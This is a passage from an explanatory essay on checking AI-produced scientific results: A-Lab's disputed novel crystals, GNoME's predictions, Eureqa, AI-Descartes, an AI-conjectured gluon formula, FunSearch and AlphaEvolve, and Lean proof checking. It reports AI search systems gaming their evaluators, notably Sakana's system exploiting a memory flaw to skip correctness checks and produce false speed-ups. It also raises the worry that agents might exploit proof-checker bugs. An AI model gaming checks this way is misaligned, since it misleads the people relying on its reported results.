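At this angle, the waves from one kind of layer arrive exactly out of step with the waves from the other. Nickel has more electrons than magnesium, so the waves don't cancel completely and a peak remains. If the metals mix at random, all the layers are alike on average, so the waves cancel completely and there is no peak.

A-Lab's pattern has no peak at 21.1°. It looks like the pattern of a known family of compounds in which magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion. In such a family the size of the repeating unit changes almost linearly with composition. It is 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 for pure nickel oxide, and A-Lab's sample measured 4.203. The share of magnesium is therefore about

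$$\frac{4.203-4.172}{4.214-4.172}\approx0.74$$

The recipe called for 0.75, so the laboratory had combined the right elements in the right proportions and made a well-studied material. A-Lab's team had fitted the pattern with a disordered structure but still counted the predicted compound as a success.

In other cases the measurement couldn't have shown whether A-Lab had made the compound it claimed. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons, so the ordered form of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ and the disordered form, which was reported in the 1980s, give nearly identical X-ray patterns. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the distinguishing peak would lie at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

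### Agreement with the target is weak evidence

A-Lab's software asked how well the target explained the pattern. Leeman and colleagues argue that a claim of novelty needs a comparison, because the new compound has to explain the pattern better than known compounds that could have formed from the same ingredients. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid\text{pattern})}{P(\text{known}\mid\text{pattern})}=\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{new})}{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{known})}\times\frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{known})}$$

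If a known compound was ten times as likely as the new one before the measurement, and both would produce the same pattern, the known compound is still ten times as likely afterwards. This is true no matter how closely the new compound's pattern fits the measurement.

A single score such as *R*<sub>wp</sub> isn't enough for the comparison either. A slightly wrong peak shape may raise the score as much as a peak the model misses altogether, though the missed peak is far more serious. The absence of one small peak may hardly change the score and yet rule out the predicted order, as it did for Mg₃NiO₄.

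Software could compare rival explanations, but A-Lab's software lacked many of the relevant ones. The team gave it no earlier experimental reports of the targets, so its candidate explanations probably often left out the known disordered version. The prediction and the check also both assumed that every element has its own sites. This is the same sort of correlated error as Adam's mistake about BCY1, where the machine's model of the cell did not include the rival explanation.

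More experiments would not have exposed the misreadings, which may have affected the choice of later experiments. A-Lab kept a list of 88 reactions it had observed and skipped recipes whose outcomes it inferred from that list. In one entry, Ba₂SnO₄ and ZrO₂ react to form Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the compound that the critics believe was a half-reacted mixture. People who interpret results may notice a problem before they plan the next experiment. A closed loop doesn't include that pause, so an error in reading a pattern directly affects the next plan.

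### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied in December 2023. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he offered new evidence that the samples contained the right elements. According to Chemistry World, he conceded that a person could do better refinements but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a reasonable defence of the robotics, but it doesn't support the claim of novelty, which depended on those refinements.

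Nature published a formal correction in January 2026, almost 26 months after the paper. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in the *Author Correction*, write that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, and re-analysed the patterns of the remaining 40 reported successes by hand. They upheld 36 and judged four inconclusive, because known phases could explain those patterns too. Referees reviewed the re-analysis. The official result is now 36 of 57 targets, and the title says "inorganic materials" where it used to say "novel materials". (A summary line in the copy on PubMed Central still announces 41 novel compounds.)

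The two sides still disagree about what A-Lab made. Its team says that none of the 36 patterns has a satisfactory fit without the target. But the team counts a partly disordered version as the target because, it argues, calculations can't represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this reasoning because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. By their standard, A-Lab made three of its compounds as predicted, all already reported by others. So A-Lab's software was right in 90% of its reported successes if the claim is that the target or a disordered version of it formed, and in about 7% if the claim is that the predicted structure formed.

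The corrected supplement also provides evidence on novelty by listing earlier reports of the same or closely related materials for each target. Its entries give the following counts, where "reported as made" includes the four inconclusive cases and the two compounds that needed human help.

| | Reported as made | Not made | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier report found | 38 | 6 | 86% |
| No earlier report found | 4 | 9 | 31% |

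A-Lab did much better on materials that chemists had already made in some form, perhaps partly because chemists have already made most of the easy ones. Still, its overall success rate is a poor guide to how it would do on unknown materials, which it was meant to find ways to make. The four claimed successes with no earlier report also had some of the weakest original evidence. Leeman and colleagues considered the fits for three of them worthless, and the expected pattern of the fourth, CaNi(PO₃)₄, is almost identical to that of a known nickel compound. The team's later refinements may have strengthened the evidence, but nobody has yet shown convincingly that A-Lab made a material new to science.

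### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

On the day the A-Lab paper appeared, Google DeepMind announced a far larger set of claims. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) presented GNoME, a neural network that predicts how stable a crystal would be. The company used it to pick promising candidates, checked them with quantum-mechanical calculations, and fed the results back into training. This produced 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with previously known ones. About 380,000 of them remained stable when also compared with one another. At A-Lab's pace of a little over three targets a day, working through the 380,000 would take about 310 years.

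DeepMind's main experimental evidence came from a literature search, which found that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. Those laboratories weren't trying to confirm GNoME, so they had no stake in its success. But 736 is only about 0.2% of the 380,000 predictions, and it isn't a random sample. Chemists choose compounds they expect to be able to make, and they rarely publish failures. The search therefore couldn't show how many attempts failed, and we can't use it to estimate what share of the other predictions are right.

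Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), materials chemists with decades of laboratory experience, examined the predictions themselves in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*. They read the first 250 entries of a public selection, then drew ten at random from the full list of 384,870. For each of the ten, they found a known compound with essentially the same structure. One entry, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, assigns hafnium and zirconium to separate sites. These elements are so similar that they would almost certainly mix, which would give the structure of Zr₄Ir₂N, a compound already in the ICSD.

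Ten entries are too few for a precise estimate. Even if a quarter of the list had new structures, a random sample of ten would miss them all about one time in 18. A new composition with a familiar structure can also be worth having, and Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed by one of the ten for that reason. But overall, they found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful.

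They also checked the whole list at once, which takes no extra work per crystal. Most known crystals have a centre of symmetry, meaning that the structure looks the same when every atom moves to the opposite side of a central point. Artificial ordering tends to remove this symmetry. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list lack such a centre, and they account for about a third of its entries. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks it, and that type accounts for 1% of structures. A mismatch this large is strong evidence of a systematic fault, though it can't identify which entries are wrong.

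About 11% of the entries contain one of six radioactive elements, such as actinium, which few laboratories could use in any quantity. *The Crystal Isometry Principle has made transparent the black boxes* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2024) cites a later review by Anosova and colleagues that found thousands of near-duplicates, including more than 1,000 pairs of identical files listed as different crystals.

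The share of disordered compounds is much less certain. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) traced only 0.73% of a large sample of GNoME structures to a disordered parent in experimental databases. That is a lower bound because the method can't find unrecorded parents. The same paper cites predictions that most GNoME structures are prone to disorder.

GNoME's developers have responded to the complaint that some of its predicted compounds were already known. They say that they used a 2021 copy of the ICSD and that they regard later discoveries of predicted compounds as successes. Leeman and colleagues, who report this response, agree. A compound that chemists made in 2022 is a fair test of a prediction based on data from 2021. But the response does not address the problem of artificial order.

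The same problem has since occurred with a newer system, Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates crystal structures with requested properties. In January 2025 its developers reported making one of its predictions, TaCr₂O₆, in disordered form. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identified it as part of a family of tantalum chromium oxides that chemists had described in 1971. The data that MatterGen's developers had used to check for novelty included a member of that family, but the check missed the match. Juelsholt also refitted the published pattern and found a composition closer to the known compound than to the prediction. The original fit had treated the atoms as motionless, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. The review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) takes the case as a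 sign that disorder is still hard for such models.

### Software that considers other explanations

A robotic laboratory would lose much of its advantage if experts had to read every pattern. If a careful refinement takes two hours, refining the results of A-Lab's 353 experiments would take one person about 18 weeks of full-time work, compared with the 17 days the robots took to run them. Better software would therefore help a lot, and some of the best recent work on it comes from people who built A-Lab.

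Ceder's group has released Dara (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to find rival explanations for a measured pattern. It starts with known phases that contain the right elements and tries them in combination, adding one phase at a time for as long as the fit improves enough. It then reports every combination that fits well. A-Lab's critics had asked for the hoped-for compound to be compared with mixtures of known phases. If such a mixture fits the pattern about as well as the compound, Dara shows the user both, and the user can choose a further measurement to decide between them.

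Nathan Szymanski, first author of the A-Lab paper, has since led work on a program called GALAXI, described in *Scalable machine learning framework for multiphase identification from powder X-ray diffraction* (Tong, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a separate neural network to recognise each known phase, and used Dara to make the final choice. They tested this approach on 61 patterns from samples whose contents they knew. For every 100 phases present, the networks kept about 97, but also kept roughly 440 that were absent. After refinement with Dara, about 93 correct phases and six false ones remained. In a separate comparison without refinement, GALAXI placed all the phases present among its top 15 candidates for 82% of the patterns. Four older methods, including the program A-Lab had used, did so for between 33% and 48%.

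GALAXI still makes the familiar mistake of adding a phase that isn't there because it improves the fit. Given a pattern from pure Li₂TiO₃, it also reported the similar compound LiTiO₂. The test used only a small set of known compounds, so it measured how well the program recognises known materials, not how well it judges claims of new ones.

Other groups are working on related weaknesses. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) describes a program that looks for phases to explain peaks the first model missed, which could help with poor fits like the one for Ba₂ZrSnO₆. *MatDiffract* (2026) combines a database search with automatic refinement, and its developers tested it on 875 measured patterns, a far broader trial than A-Lab's refinement program had.

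None of this settles whether a compound's atoms are ordered when the ordered and disordered arrangements give nearly the same pattern. Fei and colleagues say that Dara isn't meant for working out which atoms occupy which sites, and they leave that to experts. For those compounds a laboratory needs a different measurement, such as neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

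## Deriving the result from accepted theory

People can sometimes check a pattern without another measurement, by showing that it follows from principles scientists already accept or by tracing it to a known mechanism. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published the pattern that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. The mathematician Terence Tao said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that Kepler's laws of planetary motion had no explanation until Newton's theory accounted for all three.

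For a circular orbit the derivation is short. The Sun's gravity has to supply the force that keeps the planet turning:

$$\frac{GMm}{r^2}=m\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}\right)^2 r\quad\Rightarrow\quad T^2=\frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,r^3$$

Here *r* is the distance, *T* is the length of the year, *M* and *m* are the masses of the Sun and the planet, and *G* is the gravitational constant. Kepler's pattern fitted the six planets known at the time. The derivation gives a reason to expect a seventh to fit it too, and shows how the pattern changes around a body of different mass. Jupiter has about 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass, so a moon of Jupiter takes about 32 times as long to complete an orbit as a planet at the same distance from the Sun. The derivation also shows where the formula should fail, which agreement with the six planets could not have revealed, because it assumes that the planet barely moves the Sun.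 For two stars of equal mass, the formula overestimates the period by 41%.

### Meta-DENDRAL and the breaking of molecules

DENDRAL's developers at Stanford wrote a second program, Meta-DENDRAL, to find the rules by which molecules break up in a mass spectrometer. For each molecule in a set with known structures and spectra, the program listed the bond breakages that could explain the peaks. It then looked for features shared by the atoms around those bonds, and discarded or merged rules that predicted peaks absent from the spectra or duplicated one another. In 1976 the team reported that the program had recovered known rules for amines and some steroids, and had found rules for three families of steroids for which nobody had published any.

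A typical rule for amines is that the bond between the first and second carbon atoms from the nitrogen tends to break. In butylamine, which has a mass of 73, breaking that bond removes a piece of mass 43 and leaves a charged fragment of mass 30. The main peak in butylamine's spectrum is at mass 30.

Chemists can explain this. The spectrometer knocks an electron out of the molecule, most easily from the nitrogen's unshared pair. The electron left behind pairs up with one from the neighbouring carbon–carbon bond, which breaks, and the nitrogen helps stabilise the charge on the remaining fragment. Chemists can infer from this mechanism, but not from a list of amine spectra, that the rule should be less reliable for amides, where the nitrogen partly shares its pair with a neighbouring group.

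The agreement with chemistry was partly built in. Meta-DENDRAL's developers had given it a simple theory of fragmentation, which excluded breaks in double bonds and aromatic rings, for example. This kept the search manageable, but the program could hardly propose a rule that violated those assumptions. The mechanism for amines is still good evidence, because it explains much more than the assumptions did.

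### Conservation laws from swinging pendulums

In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University made a bolder claim for the program that became Eureqa, saying that it had worked "without any prior knowledge about physics". They recorded the motion of oscillators and pendulums, and the program mutated and recombined formulas, keeping those that scored best. For a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, it found the formula for the total energy.

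Searching for a conserved quantity has an awkward trap. The number 7 never changes, so it is perfectly conserved and useless. Schmidt and Lipson therefore needed a criterion that rewards a formula *f* for capturing something about the motion. Theirs took two measured quantities, *x* and *y*, and compared the measured rate d*x*/d*y* with a rate calculated from *f*:

$$\text{score}=-\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\left(1+\left|\left(\frac{dx}{dy}\right)_k-\left(\frac{\delta x}{\delta y}\right)_k\right|\right)$$

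A perfect formula scores zero, and with more than two quantities the worst pair determines the score. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, proved that under the published definitions every formula is perfect. The calculated rate is a fraction:

$$\frac{\delta x}{\delta y}=\frac{f_y+f_x\,(dx/dy)}{f_x+f_y\,(dy/dx)}$$

The subscripts mark partial derivatives, the rates at which *f* changes with *x* alone or with *y* alone. Multiplying the bottom of the fraction by d*x*/d*y* gives the top. The fraction therefore equals d*x*/d*y* for any *f*, unless the top and bottom are both zero, which leaves it undefined. The definition uses the measured rate to calculate the prediction, so the comparison is circular. Schmidt and Lipson had worked through the double pendulum's energy as an example and taken the agreement as confirmation,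 but any other function would have agreed equally well.

A flat score can't guide a search, yet the program did find sensible formulas. Hillar and Sommer infer that it really used ordinary partial derivatives. For a position *x* and a velocity *v*, one version of that criterion looks for formulas satisfying

$$\dot v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v}+v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=0$$

where the dot means rate of change in time. The energy *H* satisfies this, by Hamilton's equations of mechanics. So do *H*², e^*H* and every other smooth function of *H*, because the extra factor cancels. Changing the plus sign to a minus turns the condition into Newton's second law, provided that the kinetic energy has the simple form ½*mv*². It then favours a different quantity, the Lagrangian, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy. A double pendulum's kinetic energy is more complicated, and the program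 found that system's energy but not its Lagrangian. This fits the reconstruction well.

The point about *H*² is a minor objection. If energy is constant then so is its square, so none of these formulas is false, and a preference for short ones will usually pick the energy itself. The more serious objection is that the criterion already contains mechanics. When such a program rediscovers mechanics, it shows that the search works, but it lends little support to the claim that the program used no prior knowledge. Hillar and Sommer prefer to include the physics openly, and wrote a criterion directly from Hamilton's equations. On Schmidt and Lipson's data for a simple oscillator, it picked out 0.5*v*² + 3*x*² and gave no weight to a spurious third term.

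*Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected the comment, so the journal never printed an exchange between the two sides. In Schmidt and Lipson's defence, people can check a proposed law without trusting the criterion that found it. For a mass on a spring, whose acceleration is −ω²*x*, the energy is *H* = ½*v*² + ½ω²*x*², and

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=v\dot v+\omega^2xv=v(-\omega^2x)+\omega^2xv=0$$

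The same calculation shows when the law fails. Friction adds −*cv* to the acceleration, so d*H*/d*t* = −*cv*². If *c* is 0.01 per second, the spring loses about 5% of its energy in five seconds and 95% in five minutes. The energy could easily look constant in a noisy five-second recording.

### The Ramanujan Machine

Mathematical constants provide data with no measurement error at all. The Ramanujan Machine, which a group at the Technion in Israel described in *Nature* in 2021, searches for formulas such as

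$$\frac{e}{e-2}=4-\cfrac{1}{5-\cfrac{2}{6-\cfrac{3}{7-\cdots}}}$$

One of its methods calculates many continued fractions like the one on the right, and many simple expressions in a constant like the one on the left. It looks for pairs whose first digits match, then recalculates those pairs to more digits. Suppose it compares ten billion fractions with ten billion expressions, which makes 10²⁰ pairs. At ten digits, about ten billion pairs would match by chance. At 50 digits, the expected number of chance matches is 10⁻³⁰.

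This is a far closer fit than any laboratory could provide, but it isn't a proof. For example, e^(π√163) isn't a whole number, even though its first twelve decimal places are all nines. Number theory explains why it is so close to a whole number without being one.

People have since proved some of the machine's conjectures. Robert Dougherty-Bliss and Doron Zeilberger did so with computer algebra, and generalised several formulas to infinite families. Checking another thousand digits could not have established these general results, because each numerical check supports only one formula. A proof can also show that a conjecture is a known theorem in another form, and therefore correct but not new.

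### AI-Descartes and automatic derivation

In 2023, Cristina Cornelio, Sanjeeb Dash and colleagues published AI-Descartes, a system meant to automate the step from fitting a formula to deriving it. The user supplies measurements and a background theory, written as axioms. The system first searches for simple formulas that fit the measurements well. A theorem prover then tries to derive each formula from the axioms. If it can't, the system estimates how far the formula is from what the axioms imply, both at the measured points and over a wider range.

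The team tested it on three known laws. The first was Kepler's, which they tested using data from the solar system, planets of other stars, and pairs of stars. A formula that leaves out the masses fits the solar system very well, but it can't be derived from axioms that cover two heavy stars.

The second was Einstein's law for how much a moving clock slows down. At speed *v*, the relative change in the clock's rate is

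$$\sqrt{1-\frac{v^2}{c^2}}-1\approx-\frac{v^2}{2c^2}$$

where *c* is now the speed of light. Measurements at everyday speeds can't distinguish the exact law from the approximation on the right. The axioms can, and they also show how far the approximation holds. It is 0.25% too small at a tenth of the speed of light, 7% too small at half, and 28% too small at nine tenths. The team also used the data to compare two sets of axioms, and the relativistic ones did better than the Newtonian ones.

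The third was Langmuir's law for gas molecules sticking to a surface. If θ is the share of sites that molecules occupy and *p* is the pressure, molecules arrive at a rate *k*₁*p*(1 − θ) and leave at a rate *k*₂θ. Setting the two equal gives

$$\theta=\frac{Kp}{1+Kp},\qquad K=\frac{k_1}{k_2}$$

AI-Descartes fitted a formula of this form to data and derived it from accepted theory, after allowing its constants to stand for unknown physical quantities. The derivation assumes that each site holds at most one molecule, so the law should fail when molecules pile up in layers.

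All three answers were in textbooks, and the team could choose its axioms accordingly. The results are therefore weak evidence of how AI-Descartes would do at the edge of a field, where people disagree about the axioms. A theorem prover may also run out of time even when a derivation exists. But the division of labour is attractive because people write the axioms once for a whole subject, and the computer then tests each new formula against them. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) describes a related system that expresses axioms and laws as polynomials and searches for the law and its derivation together. Anyone who doubts the derivation can check it by multiplying out the polynomials.

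### A formula for gluons

A February 2026 result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, was new to the physicists involved. Physicists describe a collision by its amplitude, a number that determines how probable each outcome is. Every gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes its spin relative to its motion. Physicists often presumed that if one gluon is minus and all the others are plus, the amplitude is zero at "tree level", the simplest level of approximation. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) showed in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that there are exceptions.

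The usual argument that the amplitude is zero relies on a convenient reference direction for describing the gluons, which makes every possible contribution vanish. But the description involves dividing by a quantity that is zero when the gluons line up in a way called half-collinear, so the argument doesn't cover that case. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives the general result of zero by another route and notes the same exception. The alignment requires either complex-valued momenta or a space with two dimensions of time, so no collider can test the new amplitudes directly, and derivation is the only check available.

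The physicists had a recursion, a procedure that builds the amplitude for many gluons out of those for fewer. It is equivalent to adding up Feynman diagrams, the standard but laborious method. For six gluons the answer already had 32 terms. In one region, where a single minus gluon decays into plus gluons, the answers for three to six gluons shrank to short products. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, then conjectured a formula for any number *n*:

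$$A_n=\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\frac{s_m+t_m}{2}$$

The sign *s*ₘ depends on gluons *m* and *m* + 1, while *t*ₘ depends on gluon 1 and the combined momentum of gluons 2 to *m*. Each *s* and *t* is +1 or −1, so every factor is 1, 0 or −1, and the amplitude is too. For ten gluons the formula has eight factors, but a direct calculation involves about 10!, or 3.6 million, terms.

Agreement in four cases is weak support for a formula about every *n*, because infinitely many other formulas match those four and differ at seven gluons. A second, internal OpenAI model supplied a proof. The proof shows that one large group of terms in the recursion vanishes in this region, that the recursion then reduces to a single term, and that this term equals the product above. The last step holds because the surviving term contains, for each *m*, the sign *s*ₘ multiplied by 1 if *s*ₘ and *t*ₘ agree and by 0 if they don't,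 which equals (*s*ₘ + *t*ₘ)/2.

Guevara and colleagues checked the solution by hand with the recursion. They confirmed that it meets several conditions that any such amplitude must meet, including Weinberg's soft theorem, which governs what happens as one gluon's energy approaches zero. A wrong formula could meet those conditions, but few would. OpenAI had a stake in the outcome, and one of the paper's authors signed on the company's behalf. That stake matters less here than it would for an experiment, because any physicist with the right training can follow the published argument. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the work to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity, where a five-particle expression that expands into 44 terms reduces to three factors in a similar region.

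### When theory can't settle the question

Many fields have no theory from which a claim can be derived. No set of axioms implies which yeast gene codes for an enzyme, so Adam's builders needed assays to check its claims. Crystals are an intermediate case. Quantum mechanics governs them, but calculations such as GNoME's are reliable only if the atoms are ordered, as the calculations assume.

The accepted theory may also be wrong. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds a century on current figures. Anyone who accepted only what Newton's theory implied would have rejected this correct observation until Einstein explained it in 1915. More often, the theory is right and the observation is wrong. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos that seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would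 have, and the main cause turned out to be a badly connected fibre-optic cable. When a machine's claim contradicts a strong theory, it is sensible to measure again by other means.

Informal explanations have a different weakness, since people can produce them for almost anything. In a 1980 experiment, Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave some people invented evidence that risk-takers make better firefighters, and gave others invented evidence of the opposite. Participants could explain either finding, and many still believed it after learning that the evidence was invented. Suppose an expert can find a plausible mechanism for 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones. If 10% of all the claims are true, fewer than 12% of those with a plausible mechanism are true.

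A laboratory could measure this error rate by mixing a machine's real rules with reversed ones and asking experts to explain each. It could also insist that every explanation predict something new. (A strict derivation doesn't have this problem, because its rules don't bend to fit the answer.)

Even a mechanism that experts propose before the test can mislead them. In the 1980s doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were a warning of sudden death. In a later trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

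### Does anyone have to understand it?

In *Math 2.0*, a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao (2026) argued that mathematical understanding helps people apply mathematics in ways that serve their real aims. In the slides, he calls problem-solving a proxy for more valuable goals. The proxy was largely accurate while proofs were scarce and usually took human expertise to find. Now that AI can produce proofs in bulk, a field can collect solutions without gaining much understanding.

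The lecture's best-known passage is about a cancer treatment that an AI system has designed. The treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval, but no human understands how the system found it. 文婷 (2026) reports in *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至* that Tao asks whether you would want at least one person to understand the drug's mechanism, the mathematics behind it or the model that found it before you are injected.

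Tao repeated the warning a week later at UCLA. According to 凤凰网科技's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给AI，危险可能很快到来* (2026), he named power grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design as areas where a solution that is correct in the model could still be wrong for the people who need it. An AI system might also exploit a gap in the model. He considers pure mathematics safer because software can check a formal proof.

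Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would obviously take the treatment. They are right about the patient, and medicine has often used treatments before anyone could explain them. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and John Vane did not explain how it works until 1971. The heart drugs support the critics even more strongly, because doctors had a mechanism for them, but it was the trial that saved lives.

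Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues in *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (2026) that defenders of understanding lose this argument when they accept that understanding is a mental state, separate from the cure or the proof. She says the real concern is what happens when something goes wrong. Tao's example depends on the possibility that the AI system passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. Likewise, if a paper's authors can't explain its claims, there is nobody to consult when those claims fail. Hullman wants each claim to have someone accountable for it, who can say what it rests on and respond to challenges.

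In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know and so may get a correct answer to the wrong question.

Fixing a weak trial doesn't always require explaining the drug, though. If a trial measures only whether tumours shrink, a drug that shrinks them could pass without helping patients live longer, and a system that searches for drugs likely to pass would tend to find such drugs. Counting deaths instead would expose the problem, even if nobody knew how the drug worked. Someone must still understand cancer well enough to choose the right thing to count, but that takes far less work than explaining every drug, because one good trial design can be used for many drugs.

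Understanding how the drug works matters most in conditions the trial didn't cover. A trial in adults who take no other medicine reveals little about the risks to children or the dangers of combining drugs, just as watching a spring swing for five seconds reveals little about friction. Testing every group and combination would be slow and expensive, and a known mechanism can show which ones to worry about. But people have to work out each mechanism separately. If one mathematician needed a week to understand each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, the job would take 14 years. It therefore makes sense to start with the results that other people intend to build on.

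## Machine-checked proofs and answers that can be tested directly

Some answers take years to find and minutes to test. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that

$$2^{67}-1=193{,}707{,}721\times761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

Cole reportedly said that finding the two factors had taken "three years of Sundays". Anyone can confirm the claim by multiplying them by hand, which gives 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

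A counterexample can be just as easy to test. Euler conjectured in 1769 that it takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find four that do:

$$27^5+84^5+110^5+133^5=144^5$$

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Some counterexamples are less simple. Erdős's unit distance conjecture limits how fast the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart can grow as the number of points in a plane increases. No single arrangement can refute a claim about growth, so the counterexample that an OpenAI model found in 2026 needed a proof covering infinitely many arrangements. The GitHub user plby has published a formal version of that proof in *Erdos90*.

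An exact test has a false-positive rate of zero, so every claim it accepts is true, even if only one candidate in a million was correct. Researchers can therefore use a very unreliable source of ideas.

### Searching with an automatic evaluator

In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in 2023, a language model writes candidate programs, and an evaluator, a program supplied by the user, runs each one and scores the result. FunSearch discards candidates that crash or run too long. It stores the others with their scores, then gives the model some of the best and prompts it to write a better one.

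One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, with no three in a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest previously known set had 496. FunSearch wrote a program that builds a set of 512. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the evaluator checks each of the 130,816 pairs to confirm that the third point is not in the set.

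AlphaEvolve, its successor from 2025, can rewrite much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method of the same general kind used 49. A computer can check this immediately by confirming 4,096 equations between known numbers.

The evaluator is the weak point, because a search for high scores will also find flaws in the scoring. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025 and reported several loopholes of this kind. Some arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at selected points. For example, if a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, but the evaluator tests it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, then cos(200π*x*) would pass. It equals 1 at each of those points but −1 halfway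 between them.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had a worse case the same year. Its system searched for faster programs for graphics chips, and the company announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers found that one of the programs reported as fastest was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the check for correct output.

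People write an evaluator once for each problem, so their work doesn't grow with the number of candidates. But they should still check the top-scoring candidate by some other method, because it is the most likely to owe its score to a flaw in the evaluator. An evaluator also can't test infinitely many cases, such as all the whole numbers, so a claim about all of them needs a proof.

### How a proof assistant works

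Lean is the proof assistant most mathematicians now use. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the formal statement that, for any two propositions `p` and `q`, if `h` is a proof that both are true, then `q` and `p` are both true. The part after `:=` is the proof term, which Lean can inspect piece by piece. It pairs the second half of `h`, which proves `q`, with the first half, which proves `p`. Writing `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead would cause an error, because it puts a proof of `p` where a proof of `q` is required.

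For a longer theorem, a person or an AI model gives Lean higher-level commands instead of writing the proof term by hand. Lean turns the commands into a term, and a small program called the kernel checks it against the rules of logic. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) lists the small kernel among the system's main features, along with the option of exporting a proof to someone else's checker. If the kernel works and accepts the term, it doesn't matter whether the commands contained mistakes or the model guessed.

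The kernel also accepts axioms, statements that need no proof. Of Lean's three standard axioms, the first treats two propositions that imply each other as equal, the second allows a choice from any non-empty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. Someone could cheat by declaring the desired theorem as a fourth axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which lets an unfinished proof compile. Users can have Lean list the axioms behind a theorem, and the list will include any added axiom and show whether the proof relies on `sorry`.

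Relying on a proof checked in Lean assumes that Lean's rules are consistent. Those rules rest on type theory, which Bertrand Russell proposed to block paradoxes such as the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates a close relative of Lean's theory into ordinary set theory with some extra assumptions, and ordinary set theory back into type theory. A contradiction in Lean's rules would therefore undermine much of mathematics as well as Lean.

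A programming error in the kernel is more plausible, and it has happened. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found a burst of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some users began to worry that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has seen no agent try this unless asked to.

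People usually guard against bugs in a checker by running several, written by different people in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner has also built a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is sound.

### From the four-colour theorem to Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematicians turned to such software partly because some proofs had become too long to referee. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. They reduced the problem to 1,834 configurations, which took a computer more than a thousand hours to check. The argument also included hundreds of pages of diagrams to check by hand. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify it in the 1990s but soon gave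 up and wrote their own proof, which used 633 configurations and also relied on a computer. Georges Gonthier, working with Werner, spent several years turning that version into a formal proof of about 60,000 lines, completed in 2005.

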